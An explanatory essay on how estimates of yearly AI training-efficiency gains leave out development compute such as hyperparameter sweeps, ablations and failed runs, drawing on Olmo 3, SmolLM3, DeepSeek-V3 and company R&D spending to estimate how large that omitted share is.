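# Uncounted tuning and experiment compute in estimates of AI training efficiency

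## What do fixed-score efficiency estimates count, and what do they leave out?

In machine learning, training efficiency is the amount of computation it takes to bring a model to a given level of performance. Published estimates of the yearly reduction in the computation needed to match an older model range from a little under twofold to about sixtyfold. Nearly all of them count only the computation in the run that produced the finished model. They leave out the computation used in experiments that developers do beforehand to plan that run, some of which fail.

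Estimates of the rate of efficiency gains matter for AI policy and forecasting. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites gains of 3x to 60x a year and argues that a legal threshold set in training compute may have to come down, since dangerous models will need less compute as methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could come to accelerate itself without extra chips or staff. The most important unknown in the model was the pace of efficiency gains. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about the outcome, but existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

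### Training runs and the experiments around them

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running examples through the formula, measuring the error in the output and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Developers also report GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip occupied for an hour, regardless of how much work it does. For language models, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, or six operations for each of the N parameters for each of the D tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

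Developers make many choices before a training run starts. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and the batch size sets how many examples go into a step. Settings like these are hyperparameters, which people choose in advance, whereas the parameters are found by training. The recipe consists of the hyperparameters, the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), the schedule and the data mixture. Theory gives only rough guidance about which choices work well, so developers experiment. One run with one setting is a trial, and a set of trials is a sweep. Developers also run ablations, in which they remove or change one ingredient of the recipe to see whether it helped. Some runs fail because the error rises sharply partway through, because of a bug, or because the model turns out worse than one trained with less compute.

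*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments that preceded the final training runs of OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team worked on stabilizing training, compared ways of initializing the parameters, tested recipes for the middle part of training, and chose the hyperparameters and data mixture using scaling-law experiments, which use small models to predict how larger ones will perform.

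Final-run compute is the compute used by the single run, or chain of stages, that produced the reported model. Development compute is all other compute used to produce that model. Search compute is the part of development compute used to choose hyperparameters, architecture or other elements of the recipe. A failed run counts as development compute but not necessarily as search compute, since a crash caused by a faulty chip provides no information about the recipe.

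### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Progress in AI is usually reported as higher scores, but gains in score are hard to compare. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy and going from 94.99% to 99.99% are both gains of five points, though the second is far more impressive. Progress is easier to measure on a problem like sorting, where every correct algorithm produces the same sorted list and one can compare the number of steps. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this approach to neural networks by fixing a score and measuring how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. The fixed-score efficiency gain is the compute an older method needs to reach the score, divided by the compute a newer method needs.

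Their score came from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs on which a network named AlexNet set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that for 79.1% of the test images the right label is among the model's five best guesses. A public re-implementation of AlexNet reaches that level. (The original paper reported 83.0%, though perhaps with a different way of cropping the test images.) For each model they multiplied three numbers:

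compute = FLOPs per image × images per epoch × epochs needed to reach the target

An epoch is one pass through the training set, here 1.28 million images. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion FLOPs per image. EfficientNet-b0, a Google model from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. The number of images is the same for both, so the ratio of their training compute is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44. The published totals are three times the product of epochs, images and FLOPs per image, presumably because the per-image figure covers only the forward pass and training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much compute. This tripling applies to both models, so it doesn't change the ratio.

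The table below shows their inputs beside the totals that OpenAI, where both authors worked, published in its summary of the paper. It lists the models that held the efficiency record for a time. A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Date | Epochs to target | Billion FLOPs per image | Teraflop/s-days | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
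| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44× |

A 44-fold fall in compute over seven years means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Most of the fall came from needing fewer epochs (a factor of 22), while using less compute per image contributed a factor of 2. The 44-fold figure is somewhat sensitive to when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and took the other 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown note that they would have calculated a 30-fold gain if training had stopped at epoch 62.

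Hernandez and Brown did little tuning of their own for their 44-fold efficiency estimate. They trained most models with the hyperparameters suggested by PyTorch, a standard software library, such as a batch size of 256 and a starting learning rate of 0.1 or 0.01. Their one significant adjustment was a smoother learning-rate schedule, which often raised the measured gains two- to fourfold. As a check, they tried three learning rates and three amounts of learning-rate decay on one model, ResNet-18, and the suggested values performed best. The 44-fold figure excludes that sweep and whatever work went into finding PyTorch's defaults. The EfficientNet figure comes from that model's own developers, one of whom ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up (the opening phase, in which the learning rate climbs) and shared the result.

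Hernandez and Brown list as a major limitation that their analysis covers "the final training run cost for an optimized model rather than total development costs". They name two opposing effects of this. Some improvements make a model easier to train, because a much wider range of hyperparameters will train stably and produce a good model. Developers who adopt such an improvement can run fewer trials, but a count of final runs misses that saving. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, is a likely example. Hernandez and Brown made a few attempts to train ShuffleNet without it and could not get the model to learn at all. They suspected that it would have taken careful initialization. Architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a good design, has the opposite effect because it widens the gap between the cost of the final run and the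 cost of the whole project. EfficientNet, the last row of the table, owes part of its design to such a search. Hernandez and Brown thought a quantitative analysis of the two effects would be very informative, but left it outside the scope of their paper.

In one of the same paper's estimates, one side of the ratio seems to include development compute. OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, trained for ten months while the game's rules changed about every two weeks, and the team altered the partly trained network along the way. A later run, trained from scratch on the final version of the game, reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown list this as a fivefold gain but warn that some of the original compute, a share that is hard to determine, was due to the changing game. Part of the fivefold gain therefore probably reflects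 the extra compute used to develop the system while the game was changing. Their translation estimate counts only training runs and leaves out experiments for both systems. They divided the 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used to train an older system, Seq2Seq, by 20% of the Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because the Transformer had matched Seq2Seq's score a fifth of the way through its run. The result is a 61-fold gain.

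### The missing factor

A year earlier, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, had written down a simple relation for the total cost of a result R in machine learning:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

Here E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the training dataset size and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Doubling the number of experiments doubles the total compute, just as doubling the dataset does. The authors call the relation a simplification. It has no term for the number of epochs, and different hyperparameters can change the compute needed per example, so trials do not all use the same amount.

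By comparison, the ImageNet calculation includes E (FLOPs per image), D (images per epoch) and the number of epochs, which *Green AI* leaves out, but it has no H. The language-model formula C ≈ 6ND also lacks H. It multiplies the compute per token, 6N, by the number of tokens, D, to give the compute for one run. Both calculations in effect set H to 1.

Leaving out tuning experiments is ordinary practice in the field. Schwartz and colleagues complained in 2019 that papers often underreport the number of experiments, even though one architecture search at Google had trained more than 12,800 networks. Six years later, Morrison and colleagues returned to the 2019 paper's formula, E · D · H, and wrote that earlier work most commonly reports E · D (compute per example times dataset size) and most often excludes H (the number of hyperparameter experiments).

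H has a drawback as a unit of account, because it treats every experiment as though it were the size of the final run. Real trials are often shorter or use smaller models, and a failed run may stop halfway. The development multiplier, M, gets around this by adding up the compute itself:

M = (final-run compute + development compute) / final-run compute

If the final run takes 1,000 GPU-hours, forty small trials take 10 GPU-hours each and one failed run takes 200, then M = 1,600 / 1,000 = 1.6. An M of 1 means that the final run used all the compute. If every experiment used as much compute as the final run, and H included the final run, M would equal H. For the OLMo models, where development took 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, M is about 1.7. A gain calculated from final runs equals the gain in total compute only if M is the same for the older and newer methods, and there is no general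 reason to expect that.

### Later estimates and the compute behind them

Hernandez and Brown retrained most of their models, but later researchers have mostly fitted a statistical model to published results from many systems. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this in 2022 with about a hundred image classifiers. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, they found that every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the compute budget would, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They also objected to relying on a single performance threshold. Early models can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant, while an early model might need an absurd amount of compute to reach a hard one. They calculated that the choice of threshold can change the estimated pace of progress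 by around a factor of ten.

A widely used figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the score. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size N and its training data D. They then let both inputs become more effective over time at a constant rate:

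effective N = N · exp(a · years), effective D = D · exp(b · years)

The fitted rates a and b measure how much a later model could shrink in size (N) and data (D) and still match an earlier one. Because compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates add up to a rate for compute. The estimated compute needed to match an earlier model halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a reduction by a factor of nearly 3 a year.

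Compute enters this analysis only through N and D, so each model counts as one run. The paper covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and leaves out any later refinement. When a source paper presented ten or more models, Ho and colleagues gave priority to those with the lowest perplexity and excluded minor variants and ablations that left the parameter count unchanged. This was a sensible way to keep a few papers from dominating the sample, but it means the dataset leans toward models that came out best in a search, while counting only the compute of a single run for each.

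Anson Ho, a lead author of that paper, returned to the question with other colleagues the following year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models, so that the analysis no longer depended on any one test. They then assumed that

capability = k · log(training compute) + b

where k says how much capability extra compute buys and b stands for the quality of algorithms and data. Three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in compute at fixed capability is then exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times. The authors call the result highly uncertain, and depending on which Llama family supplies k, it ranges from 1 to 50. On the matter of what to count they are explicit. A footnote explains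 that they want the relationship between capability and the compute of the final training run, and that they dropped distilled models for that reason.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits trend lines through the models that reached each of several capability levels with the least training compute. One way of averaging the slopes gives a gain of 60 times a year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The paper takes its training-compute figures from Epoch AI, so its estimate also leaves out any compute missing from those figures.

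Much of the spread between 3 and 60 probably comes from things other than tuning, such as the score at which efficiency is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new language-model designs by experiment. At a score a Transformer can reach with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, a tiny amount, all the innovations tested together gave only about an 8-fold gain over the LSTM, the main earlier design. At larger scales the gain was much bigger, and most of it came from the switch to the Transformer. A yearly rate therefore depends on which score is fixed, much as Erdil and Besiroglu had found for images. Tadepalli pooled one estimate based on the cost of running models with three based on the cost of training them, and settled on a central rate equivalent to about 2.5 times a year.

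Ho's own best guess is higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, he put the rate at around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, "after accounting for all training compute". "All" seems to mean all stages of training, since he adds that it includes post-training, the later refinement that the 2024 paper had set aside. His estimate would then cover more of the final run but still leave out the sweeps and failed runs around it.

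According to a note to the same post, the usual count also leaves out the larger model in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold at nearly the same performance, but training both models took about 103% of BERT's compute.

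## How much compute goes to experiments outside the final run?

Few developers have published enough to calculate the development multiplier, M (total compute divided by final-run compute). Among those that have, M ranges from about 1.5 for a series of fairly small language models to 5.6 for a newer family with several stages of training. Estimates based on spending at three AI companies imply ratios of about 4 to 10.

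### Olmo 3

The most detailed accounting covers Olmo 3, a newer family of four models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family has two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out long chains of reasoning first. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours across all four models, of which 6.85 million, or 82.2%, went to development. The final runs took the other 1.49 million, so M is 5.6.

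The team trained the models in stages. They first pretrained the models on 6 trillion tokens of general text. Mid-training continued on smaller sets of selected text and taught the models to handle long documents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models learned from example answers, and in direct preference optimization (DPO), they learned from pairs of answers to favor the better one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the models attempted many problems whose answers a program could check, and training made the successful attempts more likely. One group of chips, the generator, produced the attempts, and another, the trainer, updated the parameters.

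The table gives the GPU-hours for each stage, with M calculated from them.

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% | 40 |
| SFT | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
| DPO | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% | 35 |
| RL, trainer | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
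| RL, generator | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% | 11 |
| All stages | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

Pretraining had the lowest development share because its final runs were so large. The 32-billion-parameter run alone took 1.05 million GPU-hours. But pretraining experiments still used the most development time, 41% of the total. Mid-training experiments used another 35%, although the final mid-training runs took only 62,000 GPU-hours. The final DPO runs took fewer than 800 GPU-hours each, so the team could try many versions.

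Whether a run counts as development or as final sometimes depends on what the team does with the resulting model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran one SFT stage twice, with different learning rates, and merged the two models, so both runs count as final. If the team had kept the better model and discarded the other, one run would have counted as development, even though the training would have been the same.

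M also depends on which models count as the product. The figure of 5.6 is the total compute divided by the compute for the final runs of all four models. The final runs for the 32-billion-parameter Think model alone took 1.22 million GPU-hours, including the stages it shares with its Instruct counterpart. Dividing the whole project's compute by that number gives an M of 6.8. This is an upper limit for the Think model, because some of the experiments served only the other three.

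The 8.34 million GPU-hours leave out the generation of synthetic training data. The team used other language models to write examples for SFT and DPO, and to discard RL problems that were too easy to teach the model anything. This took another 4.87 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD MI250X chips. These hours are not comparable with the 8.34 million, which were on Nvidia H100s. Morrison and colleagues count each of the two processors in an MI250X separately, and each processor draws about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for an H100 doing similar work.

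Energy is a better common unit here. The paper's emissions figures convert to about 2.0 gigawatt-hours for data generation, 1.9 for the final runs and 8.3 for development. If data generation counts as development, the development share of energy rises from 81% to 84%. But text that the finished model trained on could instead count as an input to the final run, which would lower the share to 68%. The right share is probably in between, since some of the generated data must have gone into experiments.

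### The earlier OLMo models

A year earlier, the same lead author had published a similar accounting for OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. As far as Morrison and colleagues knew, that 2025 paper was the first to give public figures for the development of a large language model. Before that, developers had released figures on the energy use of training but little about experiments. For BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues estimated the emissions from training, idle chips and hardware manufacturing.

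Development used 680,000 of the 1.65 million total GPU-hours, across 813 runs. The 7-billion-parameter models accounted for 375 of these runs and 269,000 GPU-hours, and the 13-billion-parameter model for 156 runs and 191,000 GPU-hours. The average run took about 840 GPU-hours, or about four and a half days on an eight-chip server.

In 2025, Morrison and colleagues wrote that development amounted to about 50% of training, comparing the 459 megawatt-hours used for development with the 913 megawatt-hours used by the final runs. In 2026, Morrison and colleagues restated this as about 50% of total compute. But if development uses half as much as the final runs, it makes up only a third of the total.

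| | Development ÷ final runs | Development ÷ total | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier OLMo models, energy | 0.50 | 33% | 1.5 |
| Earlier OLMo models, GPU-hours | 0.70 | 41% | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3, energy | 4.2 | 81% | 5.2 |
| Olmo 3, GPU-hours | 4.6 | 82% | 5.6 |

The restatement makes the change between the two projects look smaller than it was. The 2026 paper describes a rise from about 50% to 82.2%, a relative increase of roughly 65%. When both projects are measured in GPU-hours, the development share doubled from 41% to 82%, and M more than tripled.

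Even the 41% is uncertain. Subtracting development from the total leaves 970,000 GPU-hours for final runs, which would mean that each GPU-hour used 0.94 kilowatt-hours. An H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts, and the data center's overhead adds no more than a fifth, so a GPU-hour should use at most 0.84 kilowatt-hours. The count of GPU-hours therefore probably omits some final runs that the energy figure includes. One of them may be a 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, using 149 megawatt-hours. If the count does omit final runs, development took less than 41% of the GPU-hours.

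The 913 megawatt-hours counted as final runs include 84 for six models that the Allen Institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those 84 as development instead raises development's share of the energy from 33% to 40%.

Most of the jump came from doing far more experiments on the early stages, particularly on which data to use. Between the two projects, development time grew tenfold while final-run time grew by about half. Morrison and colleagues attribute the jump to the growing number of stages, arguing that a project that stops at pretraining has one main cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six. Their figures only partly support this, because pretraining and mid-training alone have a development share of 79%, and the later stages add only about three percentage points. The earlier project had also included experiments on mid-training.

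### Figures from other developers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, published a breakdown for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The figures in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* cover pretraining and mid-training:

| Phase | Chips | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
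| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |
| Total | | | 437,760 |

M is therefore about 1.6. The team ran more than a hundred ablations. Its standard test for an architecture change was to train a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s a day and a half, or nearly 300 GPU-hours. To choose the data mixture, it trained full-size models on 50 to 100 billion tokens, about 1% or less of the 11 trillion in the main run. The last item before the total comes instead from a problem that appeared only at full scale and forced the team to restart the main run. The team spent a week recovering.

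Small differences in bookkeeping also change this multiplier. The 30 days include occasional downtime. Hugging Face's announcement of the model, *SmolLM3*, gives 24 days on the same 384 chips, or about 221,000 GPU-hours. If the other six days count as overhead instead of final-run compute, M rises to 2.0. The playbook's text also gives 20 days for the pretraining ablations, while its table gives 15. Using 20 days as well raises M to 2.1.

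Hugging Face started with a working recipe from SmolLM2, a smaller English-language model. It warns that teams without a proven recipe, or with new architectures to test, should expect experiments to use a substantial amount of compute. The Olmo 3 figures are consistent with that warning, but the two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of starting with a working recipe.

Other developers report compute only for the final run. DeepSeek (2024) reports that training its model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million, the extension to long documents 119,000, and all later training 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total cost was $5.576 million. DeepSeek states in the same paragraph that this figure covers only the official training run, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments"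 on architectures, algorithms or data.

DeepSeek's description of the model covers some of those experiments. The company had tested two central parts of the architecture in its previous model, DeepSeek-V2. For V3, it compared models with and without a new training objective, tried a new way of spreading work across the model's parts, and checked that training would still succeed with less precise arithmetic. It also used outputs from one of its R1 models to teach V3 to reason, but the cost table doesn't list the training of R1. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version during the main run, so the published total includes little or no compute from failed attempts.

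### Estimates from company accounts

The largest companies have not released breakdowns like those for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Researchers at Epoch AI have instead compared companies' spending on compute for research and development (R&D) with the estimated cost of training the models those companies released. They found that final training runs made up between a tenth and a quarter of the spending.

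Epoch AI began with OpenAI's 2024 spending, as given in press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The figures included projections for the last months of the year. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, after spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would make actual research spending $2 billion and the R&D total, including training, $5 billion. If it meant three years, the total would be $6 billion.

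To estimate the cost of final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, including GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, early reasoning models such as o1, and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware than about its FLOP, so it estimated that model's cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour.

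The GPT-4.5 run would have cost about $130 million at the low end of all three ranges, which is under 3% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, and about $1.2 billion at the high end, which is 24%. Neither extreme is likely. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the final runs together was roughly $500 million, or about 10%.

A year later, two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for both companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Companies pay for a model's compute some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later.

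| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Models released | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

For most models the starting point was an estimate of training FLOP, which Denain and Wu converted to dollars:

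cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a run takes 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s, which can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilization it needs 1.12 million GPU-hours, and at $2 per GPU-hour it costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu considered utilizations of 15% to 35% for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

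To account for this uncertainty, they ran 50,000 simulations with random combinations of utilization, price and any unknown FLOP counts. In each simulation they applied the same utilization and price to every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors therefore do not average out across models. If chips were cheaper than they assumed, all the final runs were cheaper too. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but the article gives inconsistent figures for its utilization, with 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Lower utilization makes each FLOP more expensive, so the choice of range affects cost estimates for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

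MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax had not published enough to estimate its training compute precisely. Denain and Wu's middle estimate was $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The top of that range would be more than a third of MiniMax's total spending on R&D compute. They thought a large figure plausible because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of the company's revenue. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers MiniMax's final-run share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, which is close to the estimate for Z.ai. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

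The Z.ai figure may be off in the opposite direction. Z.ai owns some of its hardware, and the disclosed total covers only payments to outside providers. Denain and Wu believe most of Z.ai's R&D ran on rented chips. Any work on the company's own hardware would still add to the total and could change the final-run share.

Differences between the companies might show how much research a company behind the frontier can skip. Such a company can learn from published papers, rumors and the outputs of leading models, so it should need fewer experiments for each model it trains. MiniMax fits this idea. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to use in training. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies whose estimates have wide error bars, and the Hailuo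 estimate alone could account for MiniMax's lead.

Morrison and colleagues cite these estimates as corroboration because their 82.2% for Olmo 3 falls within the 77% to 90% that the three companies spent on things other than final runs. Both results show that final runs are a minority of the total. The close match between the numbers is less meaningful, because the company figures include synthetic data generation and basic research, which the 82.2% excludes.

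Final-run compute and total development compute can move in opposite directions, as they probably did with OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that the newer model's final run took less compute than the older one's. GPT-5's total development compute was probably larger, though, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An efficiency estimate based only on final runs would therefore show a reduction in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

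Better data may come from stock market filings, as it did for the Chinese companies. Denain and Wu hoped that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would go public, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. Compute spending has grown a great deal since the OpenAI estimate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

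### From dollars and GPU-hours to FLOP

Fixed-score efficiency gains are ratios of FLOP, while all the shares above are in GPU-hours, energy or dollars. The difference matters because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Engineers spend weeks keeping a final run's chips busy. During research, chips sit idle between runs and during debugging, or run jobs that crash. As Denain and Wu point out, a dollar spent on research therefore probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

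If OpenAI's research achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP instead of 9.6%, and the ratio of total to final-run compute would fall from 10.4 to 5.7. The same assumption would reduce Olmo 3's M from 5.6 to 3.3. Lower utilization during development makes development's share of the FLOP smaller than its share of the GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues also mention the difference in utilization, but wrongly conclude that it would make the gap between development and final runs even larger in FLOP.

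Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently even in the final run. The RL trainer's chips for Olmo 3 were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the generator to finish long attempts. They drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with 620 to 649 during pretraining. A GPU-hour of RL training thus involves much less arithmetic than a GPU-hour of pretraining, but both count equally in a sum of GPU-hours.

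Research also doesn't divide cleanly among models. OpenAI's $5 billion paid for basic research, models it never released and early work on later models. When a company's budget is growing quickly, much of one year's experimentation prepares for the next year's larger runs, so dividing it by the current year's smaller runs makes the ratio look high. Allowing for a one-quarter delay between spending and release corrects for only part of this.

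Accounts of single projects have the reverse problem, because they leave out research that the team inherited. SmolLM3's total excludes the experiments behind SmolLM2's recipe, and anyone making a full count for DeepSeek-V3 would have to decide how much of the work on V2 to include. This may be one reason SmolLM3's M is so much lower than the company ratios, since a team that reuses an earlier recipe gets a low M even if finding that recipe took a lot of compute.

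Development compute includes much more than tuning, and none of these sources gives a separate figure for hyperparameter search. The total for Olmo 3 combines it with failed runs, data experiments and ablations, and the companies' R&D spending covers even more. SmolLM3 comes closest to a breakdown, with 115,200 GPU-hours for ablations and 46,080 for the restart and debugging. Counting only the ablations lowers M from 1.6 to 1.4. That is still an upper limit for hyperparameter tuning, since many of the ablations tested data mixtures and architectures.

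## When does a search repay its compute?

A developer pays for a search once, but the recipe it produces can make every later training run cheaper. If a search costs S and lowers the compute for one run from C_old to C_new, it breaks even after N runs, where

N = S / (C_old − C_new)

A search that takes 1,000 GPU-hours and cuts a run from 100 GPU-hours to 80 has paid for itself after 50 runs. In terms of the fixed-score efficiency gain, g = C_old / C_new, the same rule is

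N = (S / C_new) / (g − 1)

If the search accounts for all the development compute, S / C_new equals M − 1. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) mentions one architecture search at Google that used about as much compute as the final training, which would make M about 2. A search of that size repays its compute in the final run alone if it at least halves the compute that run needs.

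The answer depends on how many people reuse the recipe, because they share the cost of finding it. When N runs use the recipe, each run's share of the search is S / N, and the efficiency gain including the search is

C_old / (C_new + S / N)

The search's compute should be divided by the number of runs that use the recipe. If there is only one, the whole search is subtracted from that run's savings, but over a million runs the search hardly matters and the gain is close to g. A company that keeps its recipe secret can count only its own runs, though these include later experiments as well as final runs. A published recipe can save compute for anyone who adopts it, until a better one appears. ShuffleNet v2, for instance, held the ImageNet efficiency record for only 11 months.

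A search on small models takes the same compute whether people later use the recipe for small models or huge ones, but the recipe saves more compute in larger runs. If the gain g holds at every size, the recipe has saved as much compute as the search used once the total compute of all runs with the new recipe reaches S / (g − 1). For a gain of 1.25, that total is four times the compute used by the search.

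### EfficientNet-b0

Hernandez and Brown found that EfficientNet-b0, the last record in their 44-fold estimate, was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet at reaching AlexNet's score. The number of training runs needed to offset the architecture search behind it depends on how much compute the search used. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, modeled their search on an earlier Google project that designed image classifiers for phones, and used the same set of possible designs. That project's paper, *MnasNet* (2018), reports how much compute its search used.

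In the MnasNet search, a small neural network called the controller proposed designs. The system trained each design for 5 epochs, timed it on a Pixel phone and calculated a reward:

reward = accuracy × (time per image / target time)^−0.07

Under this formula, a design that takes twice as long per image loses about 5% of its reward. The system then adjusted the controller to propose more designs like those with high rewards. Tan and Le kept the formula but replaced time per image with FLOPs per image, with a target of 400 million.

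The MnasNet search tried about 8,000 designs and took 4.5 days on 64 TPUv2 devices (TPUs are Google's own machine-learning chips). Suppose the EfficientNet search also tried 8,000 designs for 5 epochs each, and that the average design was as large as EfficientNet-b0, at 0.39 billion FLOPs per image. That makes 40,000 epochs of training, or as much compute as 10,000 of the 4-epoch runs in which EfficientNet-b0 matches AlexNet. With compute counted in epochs times billions of FLOPs per image, the break-even point against ShuffleNet v2 is:

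N = (40,000 × 0.39) / (20 × 0.14 − 4 × 0.39) = 15,600 / 1.24 ≈ 12,600 runs

The next table shows how the measured gain changes with the number of runs that share the search. It counts the search compute for EfficientNet-b0 but no development compute for the two older models.

| Runs sharing the search | Gain over ShuffleNet v2 | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002× | 0.004× |
| 1,000 | 0.16× | 4.0× |
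| 12,600 | 1.0× | 25× |
| 100,000 | 1.6× | 40× |
| Search left out | 1.8× | 44× |

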